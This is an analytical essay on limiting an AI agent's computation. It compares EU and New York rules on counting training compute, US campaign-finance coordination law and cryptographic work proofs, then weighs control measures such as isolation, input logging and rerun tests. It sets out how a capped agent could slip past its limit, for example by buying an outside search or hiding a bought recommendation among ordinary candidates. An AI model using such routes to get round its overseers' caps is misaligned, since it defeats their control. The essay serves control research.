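In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another, the parent. One plausible reason to exclude the parent's training from the new model's total is that the parent often exists for other purposes, so the new model didn't cause that work. Another is that the developer may not know how much computation the parent took. But the exclusion applies even when a developer trained the parent solely to distil it. Suppose such a parent took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and generating its outputs and training the smaller model took 3 × 10²⁴ more. The smaller model's total is 3 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the threshold.

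The treatment of failure is also uneven. The 90 rejected samples count because they belong to a batch that produced 10 good ones. But if a whole data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards the results, its computation doesn't count, because only humans learnt from it. This distinction is reasonable for training, since nothing from the failed experiment enters the model. In a search, however, ruling out a whole class of actions helps the searcher decide where to look next, so the line between a rejected candidate and a failed experiment would depend on how the supplier divided up its work.

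*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objects to counting any of the computation used to generate synthetic data. It argues that this computation has no direct connection to the data in the final training mix. It also argues that developers rarely use an entire synthetic dataset and cannot isolate the computation behind the portions they keep.

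Developers obtain better data by selecting from a larger batch, so the objection that they discard much of it is weak. Isolating portions is difficult, but the final rule largely avoids the problem because a developer that has to count all 100 samples doesn't need to know which operations produced the chosen 10. Records will still be hard to assemble when the data comes from many teams or suppliers, but the Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%.

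A cap can still work with that much uncertainty if the designer leaves a margin. If actual use may exceed the estimate by up to 30%, the designer has to stop the agent when the estimate reaches about 77 units to be confident that actual use stays below 100. The guidelines also show how a supplier could estimate use without special instruments, by multiplying the number of processors, the hours they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed in use.

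According to the industry submission, a company that modifies someone else's model may not know how much computation went into the original, because under the draft code of practice the provider would disclose the figure only to the authorities. An agent's operator might likewise not know how much computation a supplier's own suppliers used. The submission also warns that counting every modification could lead developers to avoid small safety improvements in order to stay under the threshold. Similarly, a capped agent could skip a check for side effects if the check counted against its allowance. The Commission's exemption for diagnostic work removes that incentive for developers, but the same exemption would be hard to limit for an agent, because evaluating possible actions is a large part of leverage search.

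The Union's approach to hired work is closer to what an attribution rule needs. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, so a company can't avoid the duties by paying a contractor to do the training. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if the count of operations is below the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but they describe how the Commission interprets the Act, which it has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026.

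### New York's distillation clause

New York briefly tried to cover distilled models in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The act applied to "frontier models". Under the bill text published by the New York State Senate, a model qualified if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing. A model distilled from one of these also qualified if its own computing cost more than $5 million.

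Under the clause, the smaller model inherited its parent's status rather than having the parent's computation added to its total, so its developer didn't need to know exactly how many operations the parent had taken. An attribution rule for agents could likewise treat any answer from a search larger than the agent's cap as over the cap. The supplier would have to disclose only whether its search exceeded the cap, which many suppliers might accept more readily than providing a detailed receipt.

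The $5 million minimum would defeat this purpose for agents, because the main attraction of buying an answer from a large search is that it costs little. The definition of distillation was also fairly narrow. An early version of the bill, from the New York State Senate, limited it to supervised learning that trains a smaller model with capabilities similar or equivalent to the larger one's. That definition would not cover an agent that asks a larger model one question and acts on the answer, because the agent trains no model.

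On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed an amended version that dropped the clause. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the new definition as almost a copy of California's. The clause therefore seems to have been dropped as part of aligning the two states' laws. Its removal is not evidence that it had failed, since the Act does not take effect until January 2027.

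The amended text from the New York State Senate counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer that starts from an existing model's weights (the numbers set by training) therefore appears to take on all of that model's training computation, but it takes on none if it instead trains a new model on the existing model's answers, a method called distillation. The European guidelines use nearly the same rule, counting the training behind any merged or reused weights but not the parent model's training in distillation.

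The line is convenient because copying weights is a definite event. But a supplier gives an agent outputs rather than weights unless the agent buys a model, so a rule that followed either law on this point would not charge the agent for the training behind a purchased answer. New York's definition also omits the computation used to produce outputs, whereas the European rule at least counts the generation of private data.

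### Coordinated spending in American elections

Campaign-finance law in the United States has dealt with commissioned work for much longer. In 2025–26 an individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to the Federal Election Commission's guide *Understanding ways to support federal candidates*. A candidate could otherwise get around this limit by asking a supporter who had already given $3,500 to pay for $100,000 of advertising, so the law treats an advertisement that a supporter coordinates with the campaign as an in-kind contribution, which counts toward the limit. If the supporter pays for the same advertisement independently, no limit applies.

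The FEC tells the two apart with a three-part test, set out in *What is a "coordinated communication"?* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). Someone other than the campaign must have paid for the advertisement, its content must be of a kind the rule covers, and the two sides' conduct must show coordination. Any one of several kinds of conduct satisfies the third part, including a request or suggestion from the campaign, its material involvement in decisions about the advertisement, or a substantial discussion of the campaign's plans. The two sides need not have reached an agreement.

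The FEC's treatment of requests is the most useful part for an attribution rule. *Coordinated and Independent Expenditures* (Federal Register, 2003) explains that an appeal counts as a request if it goes to a select audience, as in an email to a particular group or remarks at an invitation-only dinner, but not if it goes to the general public, as on a public web page or in a campaign speech. The rule also applies when the supporter suggests the advertisement and the campaign assents. Otherwise, campaigns could rely on implicit understandings and never ask for anything. An agent's specification needs the same provision, since a consultancy may well propose a study before the agent thinks of ordering one.

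Some commenters wanted sharper definitions. One asked whether it would count as assent if a Congressman's eyes lit up at the mention of an advertisement. The FEC replied that whether someone has assented or made a request depends on the facts of each case, and that further definition could not easily change this. Messages between an agent and its suppliers leave a better record than a facial expression, but an investigation after the event can't enforce a cap before the search begins. A gateway would need a cruder rule that it could apply immediately, such as treating every message to an outside searcher as a request until someone reviews it.

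The FEC's *Coordinated communications* explains that most of the conduct standards do not apply when the supporter took the relevant information from a public source, including any publicly available website. But if a campaign privately asks for an advertisement, the supporter can't avoid the limit by using only public facts. An attribution rule could likewise exclude existing results that the agent finds for itself, but count the work of collecting and comparing them when the agent asks someone else to do it.

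Contribution limits don't apply to volunteer work. The eCFR's *Uncompensated services by volunteers* excludes the value of unpaid services from contributions, whether or not the campaign asked for them. The FEC's *Volunteer activity* gives the example of an attorney who writes policy papers for a campaign, which is rather close to unpaid search. If someone other than the campaign pays the attorney for the work, it becomes a contribution that the campaign has to report.

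The rules also let a vendor show that its work was independent. A vendor that serves both a campaign and an outside group can set up a firewall, a written policy that prohibits passing information between the employees who serve each client. The firewall no longer counts as proof if specific evidence shows that important information got through anyway. A consultancy could use a similar separation to show that it did a study for its own reasons, and the agent's operator could then deduct that study from the charge.

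Campaign finance law does not always charge the side that benefits. If a shared vendor passes on a campaign's plans without the campaign's involvement, the outside group has made a contribution but the candidate hasn't received one. That makes sense when both sides have legal duties, but a search supplier has no cap under the agent's specification, so charging the supplier would restrain neither the supplier nor the agent.

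In 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the system by striking down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates, as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) reports. Those limits had served partly to stop donors from passing large sums to a candidate through the party. The Court considered that disclosure, the limits on direct contributions and a rule on earmarking together gave enough protection. The earmarking rule treats money that a donor directs to a candidate through an intermediary as a contribution from that donor.

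An earmarking rule suits orders placed through intermediaries. If the delivery agent pays a broker to commission simulations from a consultancy, the rule would treat the simulations as the agent's own order, however many brokers were involved. But the rule depends on evidence that the agent directed the money to that purpose. A broker told only to find improvements might choose the consultancy on its own, and a rule for agents should count that work too.

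### Where outsourced search would fit

Each of these laws attributes work based on a link that an outsider can check, such as a payment, a private request or a set of copied weights, rather than on how much the work influenced the result. All three exempt some knowledge that spreads in other ways, and the results of a commissioned search can reach an agent in those ways.

| Rule | What it counts | Commissioned search that a similar rule would miss |
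|---|---|---|
| European guidelines | Private synthetic data, including rejected samples, and the training behind reused weights | A study that the supplier publishes before the agent reads it, or whose lessons a person passes on |
| Original RAISE Act | Models distilled from a frontier model at a cost above $5 million | A cheap answer from an expensive search |
| Amended RAISE Act | The original training run and later modifications | Any answer that arrives as text |
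| Campaign-finance rules | Paid communications that the campaign coordinates | Work for a publicly announced prize, and answers from volunteers |

The reasons for the exemptions mostly don't apply to a firm's control of its own agent. Campaign-finance law has to respect freedom of speech, so it can't limit everyone who responds to a public appeal. The AI laws can't make companies trace every document on the internet. A firm that writes a specification for one agent can count a volunteer's work against the agent without restricting the volunteer. It can treat a public prize as a request because it controls whether the agent may offer one. It can also treat a study as commissioned even if the supplier publishes it, as long as the agent ordered it first.

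It is much harder for the firm than for the Commission or the FEC to find out how large a search was. The Commission can require documents from a model's provider, and the FEC can require campaigns and committees to report their spending. The firm can demand records only as a condition of buying, so it can't require them from the losing entrants for a prize or get them from a volunteer who never kept any. For those searchers, it would have to charge an assumed amount when the agent makes the request. For a prize, the firm could start from the prize's full value, which is what self-interested rivals spend in the simplest model. A question on a public forum has no comparable limit on how many people will work on it or for how long, so the firm would have to either set an arbitrary charge or refuse to let the agent ask.

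## Can an agent prove that it did its own search?

A firm that can't find out how much work outsiders did could require its agent to prove that they did none. The agent would have to prove both that its own machine did a given amount of computation and that nobody else contributed. Cryptographers have worked on both problems, mostly to secure digital currencies.

### Proof of work

A *proof of work* is easily checked evidence that someone has done a certain amount of computation. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) traces the idea to a 1992 proposal by Dwork and Naor, who wanted to discourage spam by making senders do a moderately hard calculation for each email.

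A simple version from 1997, Hashcash, uses a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. The verifier sends a fresh random string. The prover then looks for a second string that makes the hash of the two together start with t zeros in binary. Trial and error is the only known method, so this takes 2ᵗ attempts on average, or about a million when t is 20. The verifier checks the answer with a single hash.

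A proof of work establishes only a minimum amount of work, so it can't show that an agent stayed under a cap. An agent can prove that it made roughly a million attempts, but the proof doesn't rule out another billion. If a supplier attached such proofs to its usage receipts, overstating its work would be hard, but it could still understate it.

If a machine's capacity is known, proof that it spent a minimum amount of computation on one job limits how much it could have spent on everything else. Suppose a machine can do at most 100 units of computation an hour, and the firm requires proof that it spent 95 of them on puzzles the firm has just set. Only about 5 units remain for comparing actions. This method wastes most of the machine's capacity, and it fails if another computer solves the puzzles.

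### Proof of useful work

Komargodski and colleagues greatly reduce the waste by basing the proof on a calculation someone wants done anyway. They chose matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in AI. The prover has two square tables of numbers, A and B, and wants their product.

1. The prover receives a fresh random seed and hashes it together with A and B to generate two tables of noise, E and F.
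2. It multiplies A + E by B + F in small blocks and keeps the intermediate results.
3. It hashes the intermediate results. The proof is valid if the hash falls below a set threshold.
4. It removes the effect of the noise, using AB = (A + E)(B + F) − AF − E(B + F).

In the simplest version, the verifier repeats the noisy multiplication and checks the hash. The final protocol reduces this work.

The fresh seed stops the prover from doing the work in advance. Each noise table is the product of a tall, thin table and a short, wide one, which makes the noise quick to remove. With completely random noise, step 4 would take two more full multiplications and triple the work. If A and B each have 40,000 rows and columns and the thin tables are 64 numbers wide, making and removing the noise adds about 1% to the work.

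The structure also lets a prover take a shortcut by filling A and B with zeros, which leaves only the quick multiplication of E and F. The protocol therefore hashes the intermediate results instead of the final product. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that producing all the intermediate results takes essentially as long with zeros as with any other tables. They give reasons for this but have not proved it. If they are right, nobody with a similar amount of computing can get proofs accepted noticeably more often than an honest prover.

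An agent's language model could therefore produce evidence of computation as a by-product of thinking. The evidence would still show only a minimum amount of computation. It wouldn't show whose processor did the multiplications, or that they had anything to do with comparing actions, since tables of zeros count as much as any others.

### Puzzles that make hired work risky

Bitcoin, a digital currency without a central bank, pays the first person to solve each of a series of hash puzzles. Each competitor, called a miner, combines the puzzle with a message that specifies the account to be paid, then tries different numbers until the hash of all three falls below a threshold. Because the account is part of the input, a solution found for one account can't be used for any other.

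The operator of a mining pool can safely hire strangers because it gives them a message that names its own account, so they can't redirect their results to themselves. The workers send back near-misses, called shares, as evidence of effort. If near-misses are 1,000 times as common as solutions, a worker sends about 1,000 shares for every solution it finds.

Pools worried Bitcoin's users because anyone with most of the network's computing power can rewrite its record of payments, and the largest pool had recently passed half. Miller, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Nonoutsourceable Scratch-Off Puzzles to Discourage Bitcoin Mining Coalitions*, responded with *nonoutsourceable puzzles*, which allow whoever does the work to take the reward. Hiring a stranger then becomes a bad bet. Miller (2016), in *Provable Security for Cryptocurrencies*, gives two definitions:

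- A puzzle is *weakly nonoutsourceable* if, under any arrangement that leaves most of the work to the worker, a dishonest worker can use a little extra computation to produce a solution that pays itself, with a substantial chance of success. While they are working together, the operator sees nothing unusual.
- A puzzle is *strongly nonoutsourceable* if, in addition, the stolen solution looks exactly like one that the worker found independently, even to an operator who has kept every record.

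Miller's construction lets the miner choose the reward account after finding a solution. The miner first makes a long list of secret random strings. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the miner later reveal any string and prove that it was on the list. For each attempt, the miner picks a random number and hashes it with the puzzle and the root. The result selects some of the secret strings, and the attempt succeeds if the hash of those strings is low enough. To claim the reward, the miner hashes its account with the puzzle and the root, which selects another set of strings, and reveals a quarter of that set.

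A worker needs the strings to make attempts, and anyone who has enough of them can claim the reward. Suppose the claim selects 1,200 strings and requires 300. A worker who knows a third of the list will know about 400 of those selected for its own account, and the chance of it knowing fewer than 300 is below one in 60,000 by Miller's bound. An operator can hold back most of the strings, but it then has to help with so many attempts that it does much of the work itself. If the operator does less than a tenth of the effective work, a dishonest worker has at least about a 45% chance, by the theorem, of being able to take the reward when there is one.

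The weak version leaves evidence of theft. An operator and a worker could agree to begin every number the worker tries with a secret mark, and the operator could sue if a stolen solution carried it. For the strong version, Miller adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the miner has a valid solution without revealing anything else about it.

### How hired mining returns

The risk of theft matters less when the two sides have other reasons to trust each other. In cloud mining, customers pay a company to mine for them on its own machines. *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (2019) points out that such a company can keep a reward without leaving clear evidence, even if the puzzle is nonoutsourceable. Cloud mining became popular anyway because it saves customers the cost of running hardware.

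A pool can outsource work to a worker it doesn't trust if the worker puts down a deposit. *Bypassing Non-Outsourceable Proof-of-Work Schemes Using Collateralized Smart Contracts* describes a worker who locks enough money to cover the reward in a smart contract, a program on the currency's network that holds and releases money automatically. If the worker collects any reward for itself, the pool can take the deposit, so the worker gains nothing by stealing. This makes outsourcing possible again under the earlier schemes the paper considers, except the strong ones.

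Bitslog's *Theoretical and Practical Nonoutsourceable Puzzles* suggests that a pool operator could tell each worker which numbers to try and ask for its best share every second. When somebody outside the pool announces a solution, the operator reruns the last second of every worker's search to see whether one of them must have found it. With a strong puzzle, this gives the operator a clue rather than proof, but that may be enough to expel a worker. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Strongly Nonoutsourceable Scratch-Off Puzzles in Blockchain*, found that no earlier design achieved strong nonoutsourceability in practice, because operators could still rely on lawsuits or reputation, and they offer new constructions.

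The cryptography also has a flaw. Security proofs often treat a hash as a single step that needs the whole input at once, but real hash functions process a long input piece by piece. Someone could therefore process a secret part and pass on only the intermediate result. *On the Pitfalls of Modeling Individual Knowledge* (Ciszewski, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2025) uses this partial evaluation to mount practical attacks on the puzzles of Miller and colleagues, and proposes modified versions that avoid the problem.

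The delivery agent's consultancy is more like a cloud-mining company than an anonymous worker, because it has a name, a contract and future business to protect. Even if someone could build a nonoutsourceable leverage search, it would mainly deter agents from hiring strangers.

### Proofs about storage and secrets

Storage networks face a similar problem. They pay providers to keep copies of files, and a provider could claim payment for a copy it doesn't have. *Proof of Replication* (Benet, Dalrymple and Greco, 2017) describes an "outsourcing attack" in which a provider waits for a question about the file, quickly fetches the file from another provider and answers as if it had stored it all along.

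Benet and colleagues use a time limit to catch providers that fetch a file only when they are checked. Each provider has to store the file in a scrambled form that depends on its own key and is slow to produce. The network checks random pieces of the scrambled copy and rejects late answers. A provider that fetches the ordinary file has to scramble it again before answering, and they suggest making this take 10 or 100 times as long as an honest answer. Miller's Permacoin, a proposed currency that rewards storage, relies instead on the cost of using remote storage. Each mining attempt needs a sequence of reads from a stored file, and in one comparison of hardware, local storage became more cost-effective than remote storage when the sequence exceeded about 4,000 steps.

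These defences don't stop several providers from keeping all their copies on the same hard drive, as Fisch, Bonneau and colleagues note in *Scaling Proof-of-Replication for Filecoin Mining*. A provider could also encrypt everything it stores with a short key, keep the key with the data, and decrypt quickly when the network asks. It would pass every test, but losing the key would destroy all the copies at once. Fisch (2018), in *PoReps*, therefore settles for a weaker guarantee, that a provider gains no significant advantage by storing the data in some other way.

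Other researchers have tried to prove that one party really holds a secret. An ordinary proof of knowledge can't do this, because two people who each hold half of a key can compute the proof together without showing each other their halves. A key can also sit in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that lets even its owner use the key only in approved ways. Kelkar, Babel and colleagues explain in *Complete Knowledge* how this could help people sell votes. A voter locks her voting key in hardware that will sign a vote only for the buyer's candidate, so the buyer can be sure that she won't vote for anyone else.

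Kelkar and colleagues require the prover to show that it could use the key for any purpose. One of their methods uses protected hardware that certifies it will reveal the key to its owner. Another makes the prover solve a puzzle within a time limit on a Bitcoin-mining chip. These chips accept only unencrypted inputs, so anyone watching the inputs can recover the key. Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej (2023) developed a related theory called "individual cryptography". Both the mining-chip method and individual cryptography need enormous numbers of hashes. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) reduces the number by making the prover compute the hashes one after another, which is especially slow for people who hold the key jointly, so honest provers might need only ordinary computers.

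All these methods show that at least one party has the whole secret, but they can't show that only one does, because a secret is easy to copy. *Liquefaction* (2024) similarly points out that once a user has seen a key held in protected hardware, nobody can prove that the hardware alone has it.

### Why a purchased idea passes these tests

Suppose the delivery agent buys the consultancy's report and the firm then applies each test to it.

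| Test | What the agent has to show | Why the test does not detect the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | That somebody did at least a certain amount of computation | The agent can do the required computation after reading the report |
| Nonoutsourceable puzzle | A solution that whoever did the work could have claimed | The agent can solve the puzzle itself and buy only the search |
| Storage proof with a deadline | Quick access to particular data | The agent has already stored the report |
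| Proof of complete knowledge | Full access to a secret | The agent knows the whole recommendation |

The cryptographic schemes work because the designer sets the problem. A Bitcoin puzzle doesn't exist until the previous one is solved, so nobody can start early, and the Bitcoin network can tie each solution to an account. But the delivery network existed before anyone asked the agent to improve it, and others could study it at any time. A proposal to move a departure by twenty minutes also doesn't show whether the agent, a consultancy or a volunteer thought of it.

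The firm could try to link the puzzle to the search by accepting a proposal only with a puzzle solution attached, but the two would still be separate jobs. Komargodski and colleagues discuss the same weakness in a simple scheme for useful work, in which the prover completes a task and separately solves a hash puzzle. A dishonest prover can skip the task and solve only the puzzle.

The risk of theft also does little to deter outsourcing here. A worker who steals a mining reward gets money, but the consultancy would gain little by keeping to itself a change that only the firm can make.

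### Isolating the agent

The answer does not show where it came from, so the evidence has to come from the conditions in which the agent worked. The strictest option is to run the agent on a machine with no connection to the outside world. The firm loads the delivery data and a fixed library, measures the machine's computation, and takes out one proposal at the end. Nobody can search on the agent's behalf during the run, because the agent cannot communicate with anyone.

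An isolated agent would lose a lot of its usefulness. It couldn't look up a road closure, ask a customer what a note means or check the price of diesel unless someone had loaded the information beforehand. Web access made a threefold difference to Perplexity's agent, which suggests that the loss can be severe for research tasks. Isolation suits a planning job with well-defined data much better than it suits a general assistant.

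Staff can also reopen the gap by accident. If the agent is allowed to request more documents between runs, whoever fetches them may do part of the search. The results of the agent's earlier trials on the real network are also inputs.

### Recording every input

A less restrictive option is for the firm to let the agent communicate but record everything that reaches it, including messages, web pages, prices and tool outputs. If no input could bypass the recording, the record would list every possible source of outside help during the run. The agent keeps most of its usefulness, but the firm has to store the records, protect any private information in them and pay someone to review them.

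A reviewer would easily spot a report that names the departure. A hint is harder to recognise, because very little information can replace a long search. Picking one change out of a million takes 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text. A page that lists a few departures as worth examining could supply most of those bits.

The amount of information does allow a mathematical limit, however. Suppose the agent receives k bits from outside during a run. Now imagine replacing them with k random bits. The random bits will match the real ones once in 2ᵏ runs on average, and in those runs the agent will behave just as it would have with the real ones. Therefore

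chance of choosing a high-leverage action with the real input ≤ 2ᵏ × chance with random input

Suppose the agent can make 100 random comparisons and the firm worries about actions that are one in a million. With random input, the chance of finding one is about 0.01%. Ten bits of real input could raise this to at most about 10%. With 14 bits, the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts the chance at all.

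This worst-case limit is very strict. A diesel price between three and four dollars, quoted to a tenth of a cent, is one of about 1,000 values, so it uses up about 10 bits. The firm would also have to count the timing of messages, since a reply that arrives early or late can carry information. An agent that reads even one web page takes in far too many bits for the formula to help, and the firm would have to rely on the reviewer's judgment.

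### Asking the agent to repeat the search

The firm could instead ask the agent to show how it found the action. *APoW* (2026) observes that in ordinary mining, anyone can check a successful solution, but failed attempts leave no trace for an auditor to examine. It proposes a form of mining in which miners can later show that they searched particular ranges of numbers, while an auditor checks only a sample.

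A similar record could show that the delivery agent examined the 100 changes it says it examined, but not how it chose them. An agent that already has the consultancy's recommendation can add it to a list of 99 ordinary changes, compare them all within its cap and correctly report that the recommended change was the best of the 100.

Rerunning the search is a better test. The firm gives an isolated copy of the agent the original data and the same cap, but not the proposal or anything the agent wrote after it had outside contact. It also withholds any starting hint from the agent, because a hint could contain the answer. The firm repeats this ten times and permits the action only if at least one copy proposes it. An action that a copy finds half the time will pass in 99.9% of cases, while one that a copy finds once in 10,000 runs will pass in only about 0.1%. The firm also has to limit the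 number of proposals, because an agent that submitted 1,000 of these rare actions would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

This test limits the agent to actions that it could plausibly have found within its cap. It doesn't need to reveal who found the action, and a purchased one may pass if the agent could have found it alone. The firm has to pay for ten extra runs, and it will reject honest discoveries that depended on luck or on up-to-date information. If many different timetables are about equally good, the copies may each propose a different one, and the firm will reject most of them. It could accept any proposal of similar quality, but a high-leverage action can look like a modest improvement if its largest effect is a side effect that nobody measured. The firm could also use a copy's proposal, but then it is isolating the agent again.

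### What a guarantee could say

None of these methods can prove that an action came from the agent's own thinking. A formal guarantee could instead be that the agent used at most B units of computation on a particular machine, started with a fixed set of data and received at most k further bits, all recorded. The formula above would then give an upper limit on how much those bits could have improved the agent's chance of choosing a high-leverage action. The guarantee would depend on accurate measurement and complete mediation, and it would treat everything in the model and the starting data as already known.

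To turn this into a limit on leverage, the firm would also need to know how often the agent chooses such actions without useful outside input. The figure of 0.01% assumes random comparisons, and a capable agent with a good theory of freight could choose them much more often. The firm could measure the rate by running the agent repeatedly with random input. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 runs with no high-leverage action, and it would have to be able to recognise one.
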